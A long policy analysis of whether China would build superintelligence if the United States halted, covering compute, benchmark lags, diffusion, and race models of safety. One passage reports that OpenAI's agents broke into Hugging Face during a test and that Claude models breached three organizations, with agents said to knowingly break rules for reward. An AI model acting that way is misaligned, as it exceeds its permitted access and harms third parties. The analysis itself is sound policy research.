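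Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States, but they aren't typical. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Small teams have still produced excellent models, so talent probably limits China less than chips do. An American halt could also draw more researchers to China, since they could no longer do frontier work in the United States.

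Data could be a bigger problem for China than it looks, although the country's size and surveillance systems are often thought to give it an advantage. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese and American labs start from much the same mostly Western internet. More of the gains now come from post-training, the later stage in which developers use specialized data and practice tasks to improve a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates post-training took 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and projected that it would take 55 percent by late 2026. Qian describes the Chinese industry that supplies this data and these tasks as very young compared with the American one. The Chinese government is trying to build it up, and its data agency has supported 106 industry consortia in creating high-quality datasets, according to 24 Chasa.

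Capital also limits China today, as the contrast between Alibaba's $53 billion and Stargate's $500 billion suggests. A government that decided superintelligence was vital could find far more money than Alibaba has, but it could not get advanced chips as quickly. If China had to lead on its own, chips would therefore be the main obstacle over the next several years, followed by specialized data and experienced researchers.

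### If China stopped

Suppose China stopped and everyone could verify it. If the United States is building only because China would, it should then be willing to stop too.

Much of the evidence suggests that American companies would keep racing to build AGI even if China dropped out. The passage quoted in *The three main doctrines* describes the race as one among companies, most of them American. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper on AI and global security identifies two races, one between the superpowers and one among about five companies. Without China, the companies would still face competition from each other and have investors to repay.

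The president does not sound like a man waiting for China to stop, either. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The reasons he gave were prosperity and growth, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports, and those would be just as good if China had no AI industry at all. (Trump uses "superintelligence" as his word for AI in general, so he was not necessarily defending machines that outthink everyone.)

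Rendall and colleagues take the US decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government driven mainly by fear of Chinese AI would be unlikely to supply the hardware for it. A 2025 Astral Codex Ten post noted that some of the loudest opponents of safety regulation on "race with China" grounds also supported selling chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was one of them.

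Some evidence points the other way. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials about AI "came back to China". Without a Chinese rival, such officials would have lost their main reason to hurry, and opponents of regulation would have lost one of their best arguments. The public might well welcome a halt. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

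Even Alexandr Wang, whose newspaper ad told Trump that America must win the AI war, has changed his tone. Wang, now Meta's AI chief, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that, in response, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

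So a Chinese halt would make American restraint more likely, but the United States would probably still build. It has the chips and the money, several companies that already want to build, and a president who opposes limits. q is almost certainly higher for the United States than for China. A Chinese official therefore has a stronger case for the substitution premise than an American one, which is the reverse of how people in Washington usually present it.

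### Other possible builders

If neither superpower built superintelligence, few other states could build it soon. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that no other state can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI production, however much it spends. The European Union has set aside €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", but Zhou describes the EU as heavily dependent on American capital and Nvidia's chips.

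Over a longer period, more rivals could build it. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, though most presumably had far too little compute to succeed. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to cover many more countries than the United States and China.

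### A range for q

The figures below assume that superintelligence is possible with something like today's methods, that the United States stops but keeps some restrictions on chip exports, and that no agreement binds China. All of the ranges are judgments.

| Time since an American halt | Chance that China tries | Chance that it succeeds if it tries | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 0.6–0.9 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.12–0.45 |
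| Within 20 years | 0.7–0.95 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.42–0.86 |

China is likely to try because its companies are already working toward self-improving AI and show no sign of wanting to stop. It might not, because the Party could forbid the attempt, and *Qiushi* has published a reason to do so. Early success is much less likely because China would have to take the lead with a fraction of America's compute. Over twenty years, China would have time to build its own chip industry and benefit from better algorithms.

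Readers who think Chinese labs are two months behind and barely constrained by chips will want a higher figure for the first five years, while those who expect superintelligence to take decades, whoever builds it, will want a lower one. But a five-year figure close to 1 is hard to justify on present evidence. In the earlier invented example, with every other figure unchanged, the American program adds about 9 percentage points of risk if q is 0.45, and still adds about 4 if q is 0.86.

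Several developments would raise q. Beijing could pool its developers' chips in a single state project, or Chinese factories could start mass-producing advanced chips earlier than expected. A breakthrough that let developers train models with much less compute would help China more than most, because it lacks compute.

q also depends on how dangerous the Party thinks AI is. Roussel and colleagues model a case in which the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small window to overtake and doesn't fear losing control enough to stop. But once the expected cost of catastrophe is high enough in their model, the laggard prefers to pause as well. So q should fall if the warning in *Qiushi* becomes the leadership's settled view, or if the talk of joint guardrails produces limits that each side can check. China's aims, and therefore q, may also depend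 on what the United States does.

Washington has a good deal of control over the chips. If American companies stopped training frontier models, they would no longer buy many of the chips they buy now, and Nvidia would want to sell those chips to China. If the government stopped building and then approved those sales, it would itself be raising q.

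## Would it come as soon? Leaders, followers and diffusion

Even if China is certain to build superintelligence, the equivalence premise also requires its system to arrive about as soon as the American one would have. The usual evidence is the lag between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

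China's lag of six to nine months measures how quickly it follows the United States. After an American halt, China would have nobody to follow, so the halt could delay the most dangerous systems by longer than that.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

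The top score in Epoch AI's data changes hands often, but only among American companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 155.3 in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 in April. Kimi K2.6, released in April by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the same data to measure the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose parameters stay private. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled them many times and applied a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch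 required the open model's own score to be higher, the average rose to six months. In October 2025 Epoch had put the gap at three months, also using the lenient test.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

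Governments have run their own tests, partly on benchmarks that developers can't see in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On competition mathematics, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent, and it scored 46 percent to 79 percent on a partly private test of abstract reasoning.

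Both sides have an interest in the outcome. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI did commit to its list of tests before it knew the results.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in cyber skills with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar figures a few weeks later. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performs like models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it gets only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found open models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier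 through most of 2025.

Verdicts varied most on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. It also reports a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Prices differed widely, but most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test showed hardly any difference in ability.

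K3 fell behind the best American models on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the flaws, while K3 did so on none.

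More recent figures suggest that the lag has stopped shrinking and may be growing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cyber skills, and one from September that open models are about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimate that the lag could reach nine months as American companies crack down on distillation and Washington tightens its chip rules. But China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record, though a small gap in scores need not mean a short lag.

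| Measured by | Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | July 2026 | About 4 |
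| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, estimated score on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 |

### What the figures miss

The true lag is probably longer than most of these numbers. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

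Leaders also keep some of their best work private, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. scaling01 points out that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. Outside companies that host the models may run them badly. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

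A bigger problem is that most of these figures measure the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched. scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking lag with a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to match today's best model. For Kimi K3, the backward-looking lag was four to five months. But Mythos Preview was far ahead of K3, and scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match it only in late December 2026, almost nine months after its release. Followers also took more than eight months to match GPT-5. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell just short of its score in early April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it two weeks later.

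The forward-looking lag is closer to what the equivalence premise requires, because a government deciding whether to stop wants to know when a rival would have the systems that government is about to build. It is also harder to know, because the lag for any system that nobody has matched yet is a forecast.

The lag also depends on when someone measures it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. At the start of each, one company pulls ahead with an advance, and then others work out how it was done and close the gap. A measurement taken just before the next advance will make followers look closer than they usually are.

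### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of fast following is DeepSeek's R1. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, and contrasts those four months with the more than a year that open models took to match GPT-4. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours, and people started saying that China had caught up.

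DeepSeek also did it with relatively little computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is largely guesswork. Several other laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1.

The main thing DeepSeek learned from o1 was probably that reasoning models worked and were worth a serious effort. DeepSeek didn't simply copy o1. Epoch lists GRPO, the training algorithm behind R1, among DeepSeek's own innovations.

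OpenAI had already announced o3, its next major reasoning model, in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.3. An open model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.8, and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 that December. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 with 148.2 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

The four months between o1 and R1 are therefore a poor guide to how long Chinese developers needed for the next step, and no guide to how long DeepSeek would have needed to build the first reasoning model itself. DeepSeek may already have been on the right track in 2024, or it might have spent another two years on something else.

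### How capabilities spread

Diffusion is the spread of capabilities from their first developers to others. If the leader stopped, followers would lose some of the ways they gain capabilities.

The oldest channel is published research. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere built on it. The big American companies still read the academic literature, and they and DeepSeek can easily read each other's papers. A halt would not affect papers already published.

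A company that publishes nothing still reveals what is possible when it releases a product. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too and put real effort into it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. A halt would remove almost all of this help, because followers would no longer know in advance which ideas would work.

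A developer that releases a model's weights gives others the whole capability at once. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through security fixes that its developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI stresses that a developer can't withdraw such a model after its release. But the best American models are closed, so open weights better explain how other countries keep up with China than how China keeps up with the United States. American companies also benefit from Chinese models. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among those running them on local servers.

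Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is the most disputed channel. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from its exchanges with Claude. About 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into another model. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. The two sides may sometimes mean different things by "distillation", since some people also use the word for having a stronger model grade a weaker one's answers.

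It is uncertain how much distillation helps a follower. When some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were distilled from R1, the largest scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, not far below R1's own 79.8, but the smallest scored 28.9. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by ten. A follower still has to do large-scale training by trial and error to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at hacking. That would make sense if American companies stop their models from helping with such tasks, but Moonshot might also have put less work into hacking. In any case, if the leader stops building new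 models, followers will have no new ones from that leader to distill.

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Epoch mentions people who left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute. Returnees such as Tencent's chief AI scientist have brought American experience to China, though researchers also move in the other direction.

Theft is hard to measure because successful thefts may never become public. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and data centers that Google uses for AI. The secrets covered hardware and the software that runs it, not a finished model. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could eliminate the lag for that model but would still have to build the next one.

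Finally, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute every year. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, against 126.0 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with less than a sixth of the training compute. In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimated that the compute needed to catch up to an existing level was falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The estimate is rough, and some of the fall presumably comes from learning from stronger models, which would get harder if the strongest ones stopped improving. But if the compute needed kept falling, followers would eventually reach any level the leader had already reached, whatever the leader did next.

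### What a follower would do alone

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and, facing less wind, keeps pace with much less effort. Besides distillation, these companies benefit from efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and they can buy the same training tasks and datasets later at lower prices. The current gap between American and Chinese companies is therefore weak evidence of how fast the Chinese companies would progress without a leader to follow.

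Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is 4 months and the leader stops today, 12 months away from building some dangerous system. The follower needs 4 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, because the way there is already known. It then has to make the leader's next 12 months of progress by itself. If it is as fast as the leader was, it builds the system in month 16, which is 4 months later than the leader would have. If it is half as fast, that progress takes 24 months, so it builds the system in month 28, a delay of 16 months.

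More generally, if L is the lag, G the leader's remaining time to the goal, and s the follower's speed on its own as a share of the leader's, then:

Delay = L + G × (1/s − 1)

| Follower's speed on its own (s) | Reaches the goal in month | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 52 | 40 |

The delay equals the lag only if the follower is exactly as fast as the leader. If the follower is slower, the delay grows with the distance to the goal, so the difference in speed matters most for systems that are still far off. With a goal 36 months away, a follower at half the leader's speed would be 40 months late. A follower could also be faster than the leader was, and the delay in the table disappears if it is one and a half times as fast.

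Nobody has measured s. By scaling01's estimates, Z.ai has recently gained about 16 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot 14, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18 without Mythos Preview). The Chinese developers look either slower than the Americans or about as fast, depending on which companies one compares. But they made these gains with American models to follow, and would probably be slower without them. Their shortage of chips is another reason to expect this.

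ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be about twice as long if China could not follow closely, which also suggests that the help is substantial. But this estimate is about the past, so it can't simply replace s in the formula.

A follower's speed on its own also matters if the leader slows down without stopping. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will "pull ahead". In the invented example, a leader that stops altogether loses first place after 4 months. If it continues at half speed instead, the follower, moving at its usual pace, catches up after 8 months. Once level, the follower pulls ahead if it can keep up its full speed on its own, but not if it can manage only half speed, which is no faster than the leader. ChinaTalk is optimistic about this, and concludes that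 slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think.

If China, the follower, halted instead, American companies would lose some useful papers and some competition, but they would still reach the 12-month goal in about month 12. China therefore has the stronger case on timing, as it does on substitution.

### Replies in defense of the premise

Defenders of the equivalence premise can point out that followers also invent. DeepSeek designed the GRPO algorithm and a more efficient way for models to handle long texts. A shortage of chips gives companies a strong reason to look for methods that use fewer of them. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's best model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers run experiments faster. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would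 not need to do if they only copied others.

This is good evidence that China would keep making progress, but it doesn't show that the progress would be as fast. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, produced modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

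Leaders also learn from followers. American companies can adopt anything DeepSeek publishes, and they hire researchers from poorer laboratories. If the United States has learned almost as much from China as China has from it, China would lose less after a halt than the cycling comparison suggests, and s would be closer to 1. Epoch doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders, and thinks distillation is the exception.

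The example lets the follower cover the first 4 months at full speed because what has already spread can't be recalled. If the leader stopped later, more would have spread to Chinese developers, and they would have better AI to do their research. If models could do most of that research by the time the leader stopped, a follower that had matched those models could go faster than its past record suggests. But it would need a lot of chips to run so many automated researchers, and Epoch expects automated research to widen the gap in favor of whoever has the most compute.

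Another reply is that a leader can slow diffusion without slowing its own work. It can hold back its best models, block customers who collect outputs for training (distillation), and hide its models' reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and hidden reasoning is giving DeepSeek trouble, according to Tom's Hardware. ChinaTalk considers a case where learning from American models saves China about six months. If American companies then held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap between the best models available in each country might not change much.

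Officials who worry that American progress speeds up China's may well prefer this policy to a halt. But it is as hard to reconcile with the replaceability argument as Amodei's chip controls are, because if it works, the rival's system arrives later.

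## Would the risk be the same?

The equivalence premise is about danger as well as timing, so it is false if having both programs is more dangerous than having only China's.

The United States and its rival are both building, so an American halt would leave one national program where there are now two. People who say that a rival would build anyway tend to picture one country's program replacing the other's instead.

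### Two developers instead of one

Each developer has its own chance of an accident. Suppose that two programs each have a 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system (an invented figure), and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, almost double the figure for one program. If both programs relied on the same flawed method and would fail together or not at all, the chance would stay at 5 percent. American and Chinese developers use similar methods but make their own mistakes, so the combined risk is probably between these two cases.

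The second program would also add no risk if the first superintelligence settled everything, good or bad, before another one existed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the danger would end there. They list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Any of these could arise long after the first AGI, from later systems or under other leaders. They also concede, in support of the equivalence premise, that most of these risks exist even if only the opponent is racing.

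Incidents in 2026 show that a harm can be traced directly to one developer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

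Nothing suggests that a Chinese laboratory would have broken into Hugging Face that week if OpenAI's agents had not. The damage was small compared with the catastrophes at issue here, and such cases can't be used to estimate how likely those are. But Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, which is worrying in systems that will become more capable. Both companies' incidents also took place during testing, which rules about public release would not cover.

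The risk of theft is similar to the risk of accidents. A country that builds no frontier models has none for anyone to steal, and each additional developer is another target with its own security.

Misuse is different, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one developer with weak safeguards. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome. If a careless Chinese company already offers a dangerous capability as an open-weight model, a careful American company that offers the same capability adds little. The equivalence premise is most plausible here, though it covers only capabilities that are already available.

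### How a rival changes safety

Two programs can also make each other more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

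A team's payoff is 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds one that works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ. If µ is large, the most skilled team will probably win whatever the others do, but if µ is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

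Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the follower must set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If e is 1, the follower will do so whenever it can, because a small chance of a working AI is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which the follower can't undercut, and wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the follower minds losing less, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

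With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, if µ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability.

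In the model, all the danger comes from competition, because a team with no rivals has no reason to hurry and chooses full safety. Real developers can fail even without rivals, and if the United States stopped, Chinese companies would still compete with one another. With ten teams, five in each country, e and µ both at 1, and nobody knowing any team's capability, the risk is 90 percent. It falls to 80 percent when one country's five teams drop out, and to 60 percent if the remaining teams also mind losing to a compatriot only half as much as losing to a foreigner, so that e falls to 0.5. These levels are far too high to serve as forecasts, but they show that removing a hostile country can lower the risk more than removing the same number of companies.

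The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It therefore excludes accidents caused by the losers' AI, and in that respect it understates the risk a second developer adds.

Anthropic's policy moved in the direction the model predicts. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its precautions now depend partly on how close its rivals are, as the leader's do in the model.

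### What later models change

The finding about information has needed the most revision. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that when states learn about their rivals' progress, they may compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

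Information can also help developers hold back together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance their technology while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and they risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. In one pattern of behavior, the follower always races, and the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold until either the threshold or the follower catches up. When the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause. They can do this only if each knows fairly well how advanced the other is. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain.

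Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe far exceed the value of winning, which has much the same effect as lowering e. They put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on expert surveys. In their model too, the two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe, and it focuses on the state that is behind. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Highly hostile rivals may behave differently. This matters for the equivalence premise because China's program could be more dangerous if China is desperate to catch up than if nobody is ahead. The American program would then add to the risk from China's program as well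 as creating risks of its own.

Gan's model separates the effect of competition from the effect of having more companies. Companies in one country choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, while a company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. To isolate the effect of competition, Gan first assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are.

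| Companies | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The first row gives Gan's result for several companies under a common speed rule, which is also the pace a single company would choose. Two companies go much faster because each counts only half of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of a head start. With three companies, each wants about 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as it would under a common rule. Most of that difference comes from the contest for the prize. Gan also considers the more realistic case in which every company adds its own danger. The companies may then slow down a little as others enter, but total risk still rises with each one, for up to five companies.

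Gan takes the 75 percent for three companies from a published scenario, and the other rows depend on that assumption. If the danger is much smaller, the differences would probably be smaller too, since Gan reports weaker effects when the starting figure is 25 percent. Defenders of the replaceability argument can also point to the model's finding that a slower pace achieves much less when one company adopts it alone than when a rule binds everyone.

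### Less time at each level

Competition affects safety even if no developer lowers its standards, because faster progress leaves researchers less time with each generation of models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the danger using a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, researchers know how to handle AI up to a certain level of capability, and developers are safe as long as they stay below that level. Safety research raises the level, while capability research brings developers closer to it. Racing speeds up capability research and also draws people and computing power away from safety research.

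Competition also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, which are useful only if someone can act on the results. A developer gains little from such a test if it finds a dangerous ability in its newest model but releases the model anyway because a rival is two months behind.

Much of the work of preventing a catastrophe is political or legal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for treaties, court cases and parliamentary debates. Better models won't do much to speed these up. The reply that safety research needs more capable models to study and to use has some force, as noted above in the discussion of delay, but it applies only to the technical work.

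### The lesser-evil argument at its strongest

An advocate of the lesser-evil argument can accept that a second developer adds accidents and pressure, and still think the world is safer with an American program. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers build and release it, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Whether a model helps someone build a weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train and inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the equivalence premise is false in general, because two developers can build equally capable systems that aren't equally dangerous. He adds that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that someone else has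 built carelessly.

Such defenses, or safety methods that spread to the rival, could make the second program worth having. The advocate can add that a democracy is less likely to use superintelligence to rule over everyone else, and that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and solve safety problems. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the last point, because in it a larger lead makes the leader safer.

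Amodei calls his strategy for spreading good practice a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its reputation attracts staff. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

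Zvi Mowshowitz uses this admission to criticize Anthropic. He argues that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to "race to the top", and so encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he believes the safety standard at "the top" is still far too low. He also notes Amodei's remark that the strategy partly works for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a country could publish safety research and set an example without pushing the frontier as fast as it can, though its example might carry less weight.

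The strategy is also better suited to influencing companies in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same engineers and customers, but few people choose between a job at Anthropic and one at a Chinese company. Chinese companies can easily adopt published techniques, but they may not face the pressure to do so that Amodei relies on.

### American and Chinese safety compared

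The leading American companies are more open to outside scrutiny than they used to be. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees, although Mowshowitz thinks the access has fallen short of the promise. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

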